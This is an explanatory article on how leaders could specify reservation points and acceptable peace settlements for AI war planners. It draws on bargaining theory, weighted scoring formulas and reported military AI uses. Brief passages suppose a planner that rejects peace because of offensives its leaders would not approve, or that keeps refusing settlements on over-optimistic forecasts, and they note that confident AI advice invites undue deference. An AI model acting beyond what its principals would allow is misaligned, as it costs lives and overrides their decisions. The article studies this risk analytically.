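# Specifying reservation points and acceptable settlement sets for AI war planners

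## Background: bargaining in war and AI in war planning

A reservation point is the worst settlement that a side in a war would still prefer to fighting on. It is informally called a bottom line, or a floor when it is written as a number. A settlement here means a full set of terms for stopping the war, covering every issue in dispute, such as where the border runs, who pays for the damage, and which sanctions end and when. A side's acceptable set is all the settlements it would prefer to fighting on. Political scientists use these ideas, which they share with economists, to study how wars start and end.

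The same ideas matter for the design of AI war planners, meaning AI systems that propose or choose military and diplomatic courses of action to achieve aims set by political leaders. Suppose a government tells the planner to recover a lost province. Four months later, the army holds most of the province, and the enemy offers to leave the rest in exchange for a ten-year ban on foreign bases there. The planner could recommend the offer, ask for more, or plan the next offensive. The instruction to recover the province doesn't determine which it should do. Without a specification of which peace terms are good enough, the planner can keep pursuing gains that the leaders would not have thought worth the deaths, or recommend terms that they would have fought on to avoid.

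### What AI does in planning and peace talks

The American project closest to an AI war planner is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract to build a prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The military wanted a tool that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operation plans and orders, run automated wargames of different courses of action and compare their risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to use it first, for work that included developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre. Staff officers would review the drafts, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, and Scale AI promised that humans would always oversee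 the tools.

By October 2026 Thunderforge was in use at both commands, but how much it helps is unclear. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for a company e-book, advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest about the same e-book, reports more narrowly that in tests by an outside defence research organisation, planning teams finished *mission analysis* 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is an early planning step in which a staff reads its guidance and works out what the operation has to achieve. The narrower claim is probably the more accurate one, but it concerns speed, and a staff can analyse a mission quickly without learning what peace terms its leaders would accept.

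The US Army has an experimental system of its own, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action. Soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a platform meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, said a major scientific hurdle is communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems. So far, the laboratory has addressed this with a graphical interface that lets leaders at several levels of command draw on a shared map. This suits a tactical plan and would suit the parts of a peace settlement that can be drawn, such as a ceasefire line, but not a security guarantee or a schedule for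 lifting sanctions.

AI also had a large part in the 2026 American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported in June on newer software agents for commanders and on continuing worries about who governs such agents. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical staff working beside the operators of US Transportation Command built dozens of applications during the war, some of them AI bots. Choosing targets and moving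 cargo are very different tasks from choosing a peace. But at 340 strikes a day, a week's delay in noticing that an offer was good enough would mean more than 2,000 further strikes.

The newest evidence on the diplomatic side comes from Russia, where Kirill Dmitriev, President Vladimir Putin's special representative for investment and economic cooperation, told journalists on 27 November 2026 that AI "certainly" helps in preparing for negotiations. He explained that one can give a model data, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He said Russian models could even help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". These remarks appear in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. Dmitriev added that people must always check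 the output and, according to Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026), that decisions should stay with people.

It is less clear than some headlines suggest that Dmitriev was describing work on the war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026) presented his remarks as an admission that he uses AI to analyse drafts of a Ukraine peace agreement. That reading is natural because Dmitriev has been one of Putin's negotiators, but the quoted words concern "this agreement" in general, and the Russian reports do not tie them to Ukraine. He did not say which models he uses.

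A model can answer Dmitriev's question without knowing Russia's bottom line. When asked to make a draft more favourable to one side, it knows which direction to move in and can keep improving the draft for as long as anyone keeps asking. To advise that side on whether to sign, it would need a reservation point.

In these reported uses, AI systems draft and advise, but none has authority to accept or refuse a settlement. Even so, the problem of specifying a bottom line needs attention before any government hands over that decision, because advice already contains a judgement about when to stop. A planner that ranks "continue the offensive for six weeks" above "offer a ceasefire on the present line" has compared a settlement with the value of fighting on, which is what a side expects from continuing the war, net of costs. If nobody gave the planner a basis for that comparison, it still used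 one. A human reviewer may catch a poor comparison, but Kane and Chaudhry warn that models which write articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, invite too much deference from their operators.

### How political aims enter a war plan

Military staffs had to turn political aims into plans long before AI, and American planners have standard terms for this work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, as the keystone document for planning that involves more than one military service. Two of its concepts, the end state and termination criteria, bear on when to stop. An end state is the set of conditions that marks success. Termination criteria are the standards an operation must meet before it can end, and the president or the secretary of defense approves them. The staff derives objectives from these, then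 builds, wargames and compares courses of action to meet the objectives. Doctrine is official advice, and a commander's judgement takes precedence over it.

An AI war planner used in this process would inherit the end state and the termination criteria as its statement of what the leaders want. These are useful, but they aren't enough to judge whether an offer of terms is acceptable. The end state describes what leaders hope to bring about, which can be far better for them than their reservation point, the worst outcome they would accept. Most real offers fall between the two.

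The Gulf War of 1991 shows how much a carefully written aim can leave open. President George H. W. Bush's directive for the war called for the "immediate, complete and unconditional" withdrawal of Iraqi forces from Kuwait. In February, after weeks of bombing and before the ground offensive, Soviet mediators proposed that Iraq leave within three weeks of a ceasefire, after which the remaining United Nations resolutions against it would lapse. Bush refused and demanded that Iraq complete its withdrawal within one week. The word "unconditional" gave a planner some reason to expect that refusal. But the phrase did not specify whether two or three weeks was soon enough to count as "immediate", or how much extra fighting a faster withdrawal was worth. Bush could judge the offer himself when it came, but a planner that had only the directive would have had to guess.

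Termination criteria could in principle be more detailed. Leaders could approve a criterion such as "Iraqi forces out within ten days, sanctions to remain until Iraq pays compensation". But that would describe only one acceptable settlement, and the planner would still need guidance on an offer of withdrawal within twelve days and faster compensation.

### The bargaining model

Describing a correct instruction requires an account of which settlements a side ought to accept. The usual starting point is the model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon wanted to explain why wars recur even though they are costly. If both sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to something like that outcome at once, without fighting.

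In the model two sides, A and B, dispute a good worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A settlement gives A some share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, both in the same units as the good. A's value of fighting is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

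and A should accept any share of at least p − cA. That is A's floor. By the same reasoning B's value of fighting is (1 − p) − cB. B accepts a settlement when its own share is at least that large:

1 − x ≥ 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x ≤ p + cB

So B will concede at most p + cB. The settlements from p − cA to p + cB are in both sides' acceptable sets and form the zone of agreement.

With p = 0.6, cA = 0.15 and cB = 0.10, A expects to gain 0.6 from war and lose 0.15 by fighting, so the least it will accept is 0.45. B expects to gain 0.4 and lose 0.10, so it needs at least 0.30 and can let A have up to 0.70. Any share for A between 0.45 and 0.70 leaves both sides better off than war, so the zone is 0.25 wide.

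That width is the sum of the two sides' costs, 0.15 + 0.10, and does not depend on p. If A grows stronger, so that p rises to 0.8, the zone moves up to between 0.65 and 0.90 but stays 0.25 wide. It follows that as long as fighting costs both sides something, there are settlements that both prefer to war, which is Fearon's central result.

The cost term cA measures a war's losses, in lives and money, relative to the value of what is in dispute. The same 10,000 deaths might mean a cA of 0.05 for a leader who considers the territory vital and 0.40 for one who considers it marginal. Two leaders of the same country, with the same army and forecasts, can therefore have quite different floors. A planner can estimate p from military data, but it has to get the value of the stakes from the people it works for.

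Suppose A's true floor is 0.45 but its planner is instructed to use 0.75. B never concedes more than 0.70, so the planner rejects everything B would offer, and A fights a war worth 0.45 when it might have had up to 0.70 without one. Setting the floor too low can avoid war but still leave A worse off. If the planner works with a floor of 0.30 and settles for 0.35, A's leaders get a peace worth 0.10 less to them than fighting. Smaller errors do less harm. A floor of 0.60 leaves a zone from 0.60 to 0.70 and might even win A a better bargain, though with a greater risk that the talks fail. In this example, overstating the floor by more than 0.25 closes the zone. That margin equals the two sides' combined losses from war, so the less they would lose by fighting, the less room there is for error in the instruction. If automation reduces those losses, it also reduces this margin.

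The derivation assumes that both sides agree on p, that both are risk-neutral, and that the good is divisible, so that every share between 0 and 1 is a possible settlement. A side that dislikes risk will accept somewhat less than p − cA, which widens the zone, while a leader who enjoys risk needs more.

### Why wars happen although a zone exists

Fearon explains war by asking which of these conditions fail in practice. One answer is private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them. If A believes that p is 0.8 while B believes that it is 0.5, A's floor is 0.65 and B's limit is 0.60, so the zone is empty. Even when they agree on p, uncertainty about costs can lead to war. Suppose A thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B's cost of war is 0.30, so that B would concede up to 0.90, and a one-third chance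 that it is 0.10, as in the original example. If A can make one final demand, it can ask for 0.70 and be sure of peace, or ask for 0.90, which succeeds two times in three and otherwise brings a war worth 0.45 to A. The larger demand is worth 0.75 on average, so a rational A makes it and accepts a one-in-three chance of war. War can therefore happen even when A's planner has specified A's floor correctly.

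Commitment problems can arise even if both sides know everything. Suppose B is rearming and p will fall to 0.3 in a year. From then on, B will concede at most 0.40. If the territory matters for generations, nearly all of its value lies after that year, so waiting gives A about 0.40. Fighting now gives A 0.45, so it fights. B would gladly promise today not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a state that is about to develop artificial superintelligence, whose rivals might attack first because no assurance about its later conduct would be credible. The remaining cause is indivisible stakes. If the parties cannot split the good, as people sometimes believe of a holy site or a throne, the only possible settlements are 0 and 1, and neither lies between 0.45 and 0.70. Fearon gave this cause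 less weight than the other two because leaders can usually add a side payment or link another issue.

The commitment problem is the most relevant of the three to how leaders should write an acceptable set. A leader may accept a border with a force to police it but refuse the same border without one, so the two are different settlements. If an instruction lists territory and money but leaves out enforcement, a planner could accept terms that look good but later break down.

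Scholars dispute how much these causes explain. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any sufficient account has to leave the outbreak of a particular war partly to chance. The gamble over 0.90 supports this, because whether it ends in war depends on B's type, which A cannot know beforehand. If Gartzke is right, a government could not tell from a single war whether its planner had the right floor, because a good floor will sometimes lead to war and a bad one will sometimes lead to peace.

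Fearon's basic model also simplifies war by treating it as a single random draw. Reiter (2003), in *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War*, surveys later work that treats the start, conduct and end of a war as one bargaining process, in which the two sides keep bargaining while they fight. Battles change what each side believes about p and about its costs, so the floor can move. If a planner received the figure 0.45 on the first day of the war, that figure may be out of date by the fourth month, when the offer about the province and the foreign bases arrives.

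## What a reservation point is and why it moves

The floor of 0.45 was correct for A on the first day of its war, but a reservation point applies only to a particular time. Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, defined a negotiator's "Minimum Disposition" as the least favourable terms on which, at a given time, the negotiator expects to prefer agreement to no agreement. In a war, no agreement means more fighting, so a Minimum Disposition is a reservation point. It is a prediction about a choice the negotiator hasn't yet had to make, and it can be vague. In their example of disarmament talks, the only open issue is the number of inspections. One side would rather have no treaty than too few inspections, but it isn't sure whether its minimum is 12 or 13.

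### The target, the opening demand and other near relatives

Much of the vocabulary for bottom lines comes from the study of labour disputes and business deals. *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), by Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, drew partly on McKersie's interviews with both sides of the United Auto Workers' talks with the International Harvester Company, according to MIT Sloan. The book separates a party's target, the result it hopes for, from its resistance point, the result below which it would rather break off talks. Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) calls the same limit a "reservation price". Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes* popularised the phrase "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA.

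Suppose A first asks for 0.90 of the territory (its opening demand), hopes to end up with 0.65 (its target), and would rather fight than take less than 0.45 (its reservation point). Its best alternative is war, since that is what A will do if the talks fail. In *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course handout, Rowe defines the reservation point as the point at which the best alternative becomes preferable to negotiating. When the sides dispute a single good, the war and the barely acceptable settlement are both worth 0.45 to A, so confusing the best alternative with the reservation point does little harm. The confusion matters more when a settlement covers several issues, because many different settlements can then match the value of the war, such as the whole province without compensation or half the province with large compensation.

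In many relationships, each side's best alternative to a deal depends on the other side. *BATNAs in negotiation* makes this point to criticise how people often describe a best alternative, as an independent outside option like a rival job offer. War is a clear case of this dependence, since A's prospects without a deal depend on how hard B fights.

A red line concerns one term, whereas a reservation point concerns a whole settlement. A has a red line if, for example, it would refuse foreign bases in the province whatever it got in return. But an offer can cross no red line and still be worse for A than fighting on, perhaps because A would recover only a tenth of the province. Governments can lose track of which demands are red lines. Millman (2017), in *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Great Britain and Ireland)*, finds that Britain's permanent aims in the First World War were to restore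 Belgium and to keep a balance of power in Europe by defending France and chastening Germany. But its list of secondary aims grew very long, partly because of coalition diplomacy, and people came to mistake many of them for non-negotiable ones.

Iklé and Leites explain why subtracting an allowance for bluff from the opening demand does not give the floor of a state defending the status quo. An employer usually expects to concede some rise in wages, so its opening offer leaves room to move. A state facing a demand for its territory normally starts from the status quo and, at that moment, would accept nothing less, so its opening position, target and floor are the same. Third parties may treat the two sides' opening positions as the ends of a real bargaining range and propose something in the middle, which the defender likes less than no agreement.

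### Values and beliefs in one number

A's floor is p − cA. The probability of winning, p, is a belief about the war, while the cost term, cA, combines a forecast of losses with how much the leader minds them. A leader who says "we need at least 0.45" has combined wants and expectations in one number, and the planner can't separate them.

Two possible leaders of A could state the same floor of 0.45 for different reasons. One is confident of victory but hates casualties, with p at 0.8 and cA at 0.35. The other is less confident but thinks the territory vital, with p at 0.5 and cA at 0.05. If new intelligence suggests that the remaining fighting will take twice as many lives and twice as much money as they had expected, the confident leader's floor falls to 0.10 and the other's to 0.40. If B then offers a quarter of the territory, the confident leader should accept and the other should refuse.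 A planner that had only the figure 0.45 could not tell which leader it was working for, so it could not tell whether to accept the offer.

A leader therefore derives a reservation point from a forecast and from basic preferences, such as wanting the province back or wanting fewer deaths. The reservation point should change when the forecast does.

### What an outdated floor does

In the original example, p is 0.6, cA is 0.15 and cB is 0.10. If the planner keeps the floor of 0.45 after p has changed, it may reject settlements that are better than war (if p fell) or accept ones that are worse (if p rose).

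| Probability that A wins (p) | A's true floor | Most that B will concede | Effect of keeping the floor at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | The planner sees no zone of agreement, and A fights a war worth 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.70 | The floor is correct |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.90 | The planner may accept between 0.45 and 0.65, which is worse for A than war |

If the war goes badly and p falls to 0.5, B will still concede up to 0.60, so a planner with a floor of 0.45 can find a deal. The planner finds no acceptable deal only once p has fallen by more than 0.25, which is again the sum of the two sides' costs. If the war goes well, any rise in p makes the old floor too low. Whether that does harm depends on how the planner bargains. A planner that holds out for the best terms it can get may reach 0.70 or more without ever using the floor, but B can exploit one that accepts the first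 offer above 0.45.

A floor can also go out of date even if nobody has learned anything new. Only future costs count when deciding whether to continue, because no settlement can recover the lives and money already lost. Suppose A has already borne 0.10 of its expected cost of 0.15, and p is still 0.6. The remaining cost is 0.05, so the value of fighting on has risen from 0.45 to 0.55.

### Learning from battles and refusals

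*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models how governments revise their forecasts as they fight. Two sides take turns making offers. Each refusal leads to a battle over one military objective, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins everything. If both sides know how likely each is to win a battle, they settle at once. A companion paper, *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model* (Slantchev, 2002), shows that Fearon's central result holds from every military position. A victory makes the winner demand more, but there is always something to gain from settling.

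War continues in the 2003 model because one side doesn't know how strong its enemy is. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak, moderate or strong, which would give A a 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 chance of winning any one battle. A's average estimate is 0.5. If A loses a battle, it should lower the estimate to about 0.45, because a strong B was more likely to win. Suppose instead that A makes an offer only a weak B would accept, and B refuses. A can now rule out a weak B, so its estimate falls to 0.40, a larger drop than after the defeat.

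In Slantchev's model, A quickly learns which of three types of enemy B is, provided both sides care enough about the future. A weak B accepts the first offer. A moderate B refuses and makes a counteroffer that A accepts. A strong B makes a demand that it knows A will reject, and takes the losses of another battle to show its strength. A then makes an offer that even a strong B accepts.

Slantchev concludes that bargaining provides more precise information than battles but is easier to manipulate, since battle outcomes are hard to fake. He acknowledges that some of that precision comes from the model's rule that a side must answer every rejected offer with an offer of its own. For an AI war planner, this means that B's refusal is evidence about A's own floor, which a planner would miss if it revised its forecast only after battles.

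Real bargainers may not behave as such models predict. In *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, Chang, Kim and Lim (2026) tested a related theory in a laboratory experiment where sellers did not know how much the buyer valued the good. The theory suggests that a seller does better when the buyer has an outside option, but sellers in the experiment did better when the buyer had none. A planner that interpreted every refusal as a calculated signal could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

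What A is uncertain about also matters. Robert Powell studied this in a 2004 model of bargaining during war, which *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) discusses and extends. B's costs don't affect A's own value of fighting on. If A is unsure only about those costs, the sides settle with almost no fighting when they can exchange offers quickly. If A is unsure about B's military strength, it is also unsure about its own floor. In Powell's model the sides may then have to fight at least one battle, and Fearon and Jin find that the war can last for years.

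Fearon and Jin derive a floor for a government fighting rebels. With the whole good worth 1, the least that the government should accept is

[g(1 − δ) + δγ] / (1 − δβ)

where g is what the government gets in each period while the war lasts, γ is its chance of outright victory in a period, β is the chance that neither side wins in that period, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Suppose g is 0.2, δ is 0.95 and β is 0.9. Against weak rebels, with γ at 0.08, the floor is about 0.59. Against strong rebels, with γ at 0.04, it is about 0.33. The government wants the same things in both cases. Its leaders could be completely clear about their values and still not know which floor was theirs.

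Their model also suggests that outsiders may not notice when a floor moves. Each side fears that a concession will reveal weakness and lead the other to ask for more, so public war aims can stay the same through long stretches of fighting and then shift suddenly. A planner shouldn't infer from an unchanged public demand that its leader's floor is also unchanged.

### Negotiation can change what the parties want

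In these models, beliefs can change but values stay fixed. Iklé and Leites doubted that negotiators have known and stable preferences. They saw the change in each side's minimum as the essence of negotiation, and listed ways one side can change the other's minimum. Some of these work by changing beliefs. For example, an army that advances during armistice talks makes continued war look worse to the enemy. Similarly, supporters of European integration told their nationalist opponents that the Common Market would reduce sovereignty less than they feared.

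Other changes are harder to describe as learning. Once negotiators expect a border to follow a certain river, they may come to find any line far from it unacceptable. A negotiator who has received several concessions may feel obliged to return one, even if that means accepting terms that seemed worse than no agreement when the talks began. Admiral C. Turner Joy, who negotiated for the United Nations Command in the Korean War, objected to conceding in this way, writing that one does not compromise with a man who insists that two plus two equal six. Iklé and Leites replied that in politics people often do compromise with him, because the talks lead them to revise their own minimum and come to accept five. Joy's own account contains examples of this.

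The paper offers definitions and examples but no measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Iklé and Leites also leave open whether negotiators have stable preferences they aren't aware of or no stable preferences at all. If the preferences exist, better questions might reveal them before the war. But if leaders form them during the talks, even an instruction that gave an AI war planner only values would go out of date.

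### Minimum demands in the First World War

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) examined how governments' minimum terms changed during the First World War. He combined detailed case studies of Germany, Russia, France and Britain with a statistical study of leaders' fates and the length of wars. Nobody can observe a minimum demand directly, so the case studies depend on interpreting the historical record. Richard Ned Lebow reviewed the book favourably but allowed that one could disagree with particular interpretations.

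Goemans starts from the bargaining model, in which a side raises its minimum terms after good news about the war's outcome or costs and lowers them after bad news. His example of a winner raising its demands is the negotiation at Brest-Litovsk. On 10 February 1918, Trotsky and some other Bolshevik leaders thought Russia could leave the war by refusing to fight. Germany announced on the 16th that it would continue the war, then advanced against little opposition. The Bolsheviks accepted the German terms on the 21st. Germany issued harsher ones on the 23rd, and the Bolsheviks signalled the next day that they would accept those too. A German planner still following instructions from early February might have closed the deal on the 21st. The harsher terms don't prove that Germany's minimum had risen, though, because a government can demand more than its minimum when the enemy can't resist.

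Goemans also points out that a victory brings peace closer only if the losing side lowers its demands by more than the winning side raises its own. In the earlier case, A puts p at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.5, so A's floor is 0.05 above B's limit. A then wins a battle and raises its estimate to 0.85, which raises its floor to 0.70. If the defeat convinces B that p is 0.65, B will concede up to 0.75, and both sides will accept any settlement between 0.70 and 0.75. If B attributes the defeat to bad luck and raises its estimate only to 0.52, it will concede up to 0.62, and the gap widens to 0.08.

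Some governments kept or even raised their aims after learning that they would probably lose. Goemans attributes this to what leaders expect to happen to them at home. Leaders of semi-repressive regimes, which exclude a substantial part of the population from power, expect severe punishment even for a moderate defeat. A total defeat would be little worse for them, so they keep fighting for a small chance of victory, which Goemans calls a "gamble for resurrection". Suppose A's leader expects a death sentence after any settlement below 0.50. With p at 0.3, A's floor as a country is 0.15, but the leader would refuse 0.40 because fighting on offers a 30% chance of winning and surviving.

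Germany is one of the clearest cases. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, German aims expanded in the second half of the First World War even as the prospects of victory shrank. The encyclopedia attributes this to the growing power of the Supreme Military Command, which is a different explanation from fear of punishment, though both could be true. On either account, a planner would have been wrong to infer from Germany's rising demands that its leaders had become more confident.

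### Giving the planner values only

A stated floor goes out of date when the forecast behind it changes, so one remedy is for the leaders to specify only how much each settlement is worth to them and how they weigh it against lives and money. The planner would estimate p and the remaining losses, and recompute the floor as the war went on. When p fell to 0.3, it would lower the floor from 0.45 to 0.15 and could accept B's 0.40. When expected losses doubled, it would make the right correction for either the confident leader or the gloomy one.

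The drawback is that the planner's forecast now determines when the war ends. If p is really 0.6 but the planner estimates 0.9, it computes a floor of 0.75, the same overstated floor that led to a needless war in the earlier example. The mistake is harder to notice here because the leaders approved only the values, which were correct.

The planner can also change the quantities it forecasts, because it chooses or proposes the campaign. Suppose the current plan gives A a p of 0.6 at a cost of 0.15, and the planner then devises an offensive that would raise p to 0.75 at a cost of 0.20. The value of fighting on rises from 0.45 to 0.55, so an offer of 0.50 that was acceptable before is now too low, although nothing has happened on the battlefield. The new floor is correct if A's leaders would approve the offensive and the estimates are sound. If the leaders would never approve it, the planner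 is rejecting peace because of an offensive that A won't launch. The planner therefore needs to know which campaigns its leaders would allow before it can compute a floor. *BATNAs in negotiation* uses the term "re-set no" for a refusal that gives a side time to improve its position away from the table. A planner that was too optimistic about its next offensive could keep refusing on those grounds for as long as the war lasted.

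Leaders also have to forecast whether the enemy will keep a settlement, because its worth depends on that. Suppose B offers 0.60 but may rearm and break the agreement within a year, leaving A in a war worth only 0.15 to it. If A puts the chance of that at 30%, the offer is worth about 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.465, just above A's floor of 0.45. At 40% it is worth about 0.42, which is below the floor, and A should fight on. Slantchev sets this problem aside by assuming that both sides keep any agreement, and notes that doubts about enforcement could only make a settlement harder to reach. Goemans illustrates the danger with the Munich crisis of 1938, when Hitler promised that the Sudetenland would be his last demand. The territory Czechoslovakia gave up contained its main defensive works along the German border, and losing them made it easier for Germany to invade the rest of the country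 in March 1939.

Instead of assigning values to the terms, leaders could assign them to later outcomes, such as who governs the province in ten years and how many people have died by then. This would more cleanly separate what leaders want from what they expect. But the planner would then have to forecast the peace as well as the war, and it would probably have less evidence about whether an enemy will keep its promises than about whether an army can take a town.

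A more modest approach is to keep the stated floor and record the forecast behind it. The instruction might set a floor of 0.45, assuming that p is about 0.6 and that the rest of the war will kill no more than 10,000 people. The planner could request a new floor whenever its own estimates moved far from those figures. Leaders could then settle the disagreement over the forecast before they had a peace offer to answer.

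## Reservation values set by number or scoring formula

A single figure such as 0.45 can serve as a floor when territory is the only issue. Most real offers also cover guarantees, prisoners, money and sanctions, so leaders who want to give an AI war planner a numerical floor must first tell it how to score a whole settlement. The usual tool is a scoring formula, which weights each term and adds up the results. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, traces the theory to a summer at the RAND Corporation in 1964, when he found that analysts often neglected competing objectives and let hard data crowd out softer considerations.

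### Building the formula

Suppose A and B are fighting over three issues: A's share of a province, a security guarantee for A from an outside power, and the return of A's prisoners. A's staff first identify the worst and best result on each issue and score every result from 0 to 1. Getting none of the province scores 0, getting all of it scores 1, and getting 60% scores 0.6. The guarantee scores 1 if A gets it in full and 0 if A gets none, and the prisoners score 1 if they come home and 0 if they don't. The score of a settlement is then

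w₁ × province + w₂ × guarantee + w₃ × prisoners

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 100. The worst possible settlement scores 0 and the best scores 100.

To set the weights, the staff ask the leaders to imagine the worst settlement and pick the one issue they would most like to move from its worst result to its best. If the leaders pick the province, the staff give that swing a provisional 100 points and ask how much the other swings are worth in comparison. If the leaders answer 70 for the guarantee and 30 for the prisoners, the total is 200, so the staff halve each number to get weights of 50, 35 and 15.

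The staff ask about swings because a weight applies to a particular range of results. Suppose the talks can only decide whether A gets 40% or 80% of the province. That swing is worth 20 of the old points, against 35 for the guarantee and 15 for the prisoners, so the rescaled weights are about 29 for territory, 50 for the guarantee and 21 for the prisoners. A leader asked only how important territory is might call it the most important issue for both ranges.

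The floor is the expected score of fighting on. Suppose A has a 65% chance of winning the war and getting all three things, which would score 100, and otherwise gets nothing. The average is 65, but the leaders must also subtract points for the losses from further fighting. If they think those losses would be as bad as leaving every prisoner in B's hands, they subtract 15 points and the floor is 50. This assumes the leaders are risk-neutral.

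Any reservation value for a war implies that comparison, though few leaders would enjoy making it. The forecast is also unreliable. When Raiffa and his colleagues asked business experts for ranges that should contain the true figure half the time, the ranges contained it only about a third of the time.

### Four offers and two sets of weights

Suppose B might offer any of four settlements. The table scores each one twice, with the leaders' true weights and with mistaken weights that the staff might have recorded after a hurried conversation.

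| Settlement | A's share of the province | Guarantee | Prisoners returned | Score with weights 50, 35, 15 | Score with weights 65, 20, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.6 | None | Yes | 45 | 54 |
| X | 0.4 | Full | No | 55 | 46 |
| Y | 0.8 | None | No | 40 | 52 |
| Z | 0.2 | Full | Yes | 60 | 48 |

X and Z clear the floor of 50 with the true weights, but W and Y clear it instead with the mistaken ones. The floor is the same in both cases because winning everything still scores 100 and the prisoners still weigh 15. A planner with the mistaken weights would accept W and Y, which its leaders consider worse than war, and refuse X and Z, which they consider better.

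The two sets of weights differ on how much territory the guarantee is worth. Weights of 50 and 35 make a full guarantee worth 70% of the province (35 ÷ 50), while weights of 65 and 20 make it worth about 31%. The same minister could easily give both answers within a week. Raiffa found that experts often gave incoherent answers to hypothetical questions, so he learned to ask each question both ways and confront the inconsistencies openly. A's staff could ask how much of the province the leaders would give up to get the guarantee, and later how much more of the province they would need to do without it.

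Another safeguard is to define the floor by a reference settlement that the leaders consider just as good as fighting on. Suppose they name 70% of the province with the prisoners home and no guarantee. This scores 50 with the true weights and 60.5 with the mistaken ones, so the floor now changes with the weights. The planner with the mistaken weights would correctly refuse W and Y, which it scores at 54 and 52. It would still wrongly refuse X and Z, but its errors would fall from four to two.

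It helps with W because W is the same as the reference settlement except that A gets less land, so W is worse whatever the weights. It doesn't help with X and Z because they include a guarantee and the reference settlement does not. The leaders could add a second reference settlement that includes a guarantee, such as 30% of the province with a full guarantee and no prisoners. This also scores 50 with the true weights, but with the mistaken weights it scores 39.5 and the first reference settlement scores 60.5. Since the leaders have called the two equally good, the staff could tell from the 21-point gap that the weights are wrong.

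Even correct weights can give the wrong score if the value of one issue depends on another. Adding up the scores assumes what Raiffa calls *preferential independence*, meaning that the trade-off between some issues doesn't depend on the results of the rest. Suppose A's leaders think land without a guarantee is worth only half as much, since B may take it back. W would then be worth 30 and Y only 20, while X and Z would keep their scores. No choice of the three weights can express that view. The staff could replace the two issues with a single one, such as "land that A can expect to keep", but the leaders would then have more combinations to judge. The score for territory should also jump between 50% and 60% if that is where A would gain the provincial capital.

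### The method's record in diplomacy

American negotiators have used such formulas in talks with Panama and the Philippines and at a conference on oil tankers. *Supporting Negotiations* (Spector, 1993) describes how analysts drew out the negotiators' preferences, built a model from them, and used the results to help the negotiators compare strategies. For the 1978 talks over American bases in the Philippines, the American team scored its own preferences and its guesses about the other side's. An analyst then tested how attractive each of many packages would be to both governments.

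Raiffa's 1982 book on negotiation describes similar work for the Panama Canal talks in 1974. The American side divided 100 points among ten issues. It gave 22 each to its rights to defend and to use the canal, 15 to land and water, 14 to the right to expand the canal, and 11 to the length of the treaty. It gave only 4 to compensation and 2 to jurisdiction. The estimated weights for Panama were quite different, with 11 for compensation, 7 for jurisdiction and 13 for Panama's own part in defending the canal, to which the Americans gave 2.

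The final agreement fits those weights fairly well. The *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977* recognised Panama as the territorial sovereign and gave the United States the rights to operate and defend the canal for the life of the treaty. This fit doesn't prove that the scores produced the treaty, since a competent negotiator might have seen the same exchange without them. The weights also did not represent everyone who had a say. Republican senators' opposition held up the treaty after the two governments had agreed on its principles in 1974, and the American public disliked the prospect of losing the canal. Given that opposition, two points out of 100 for jurisdiction looks low.

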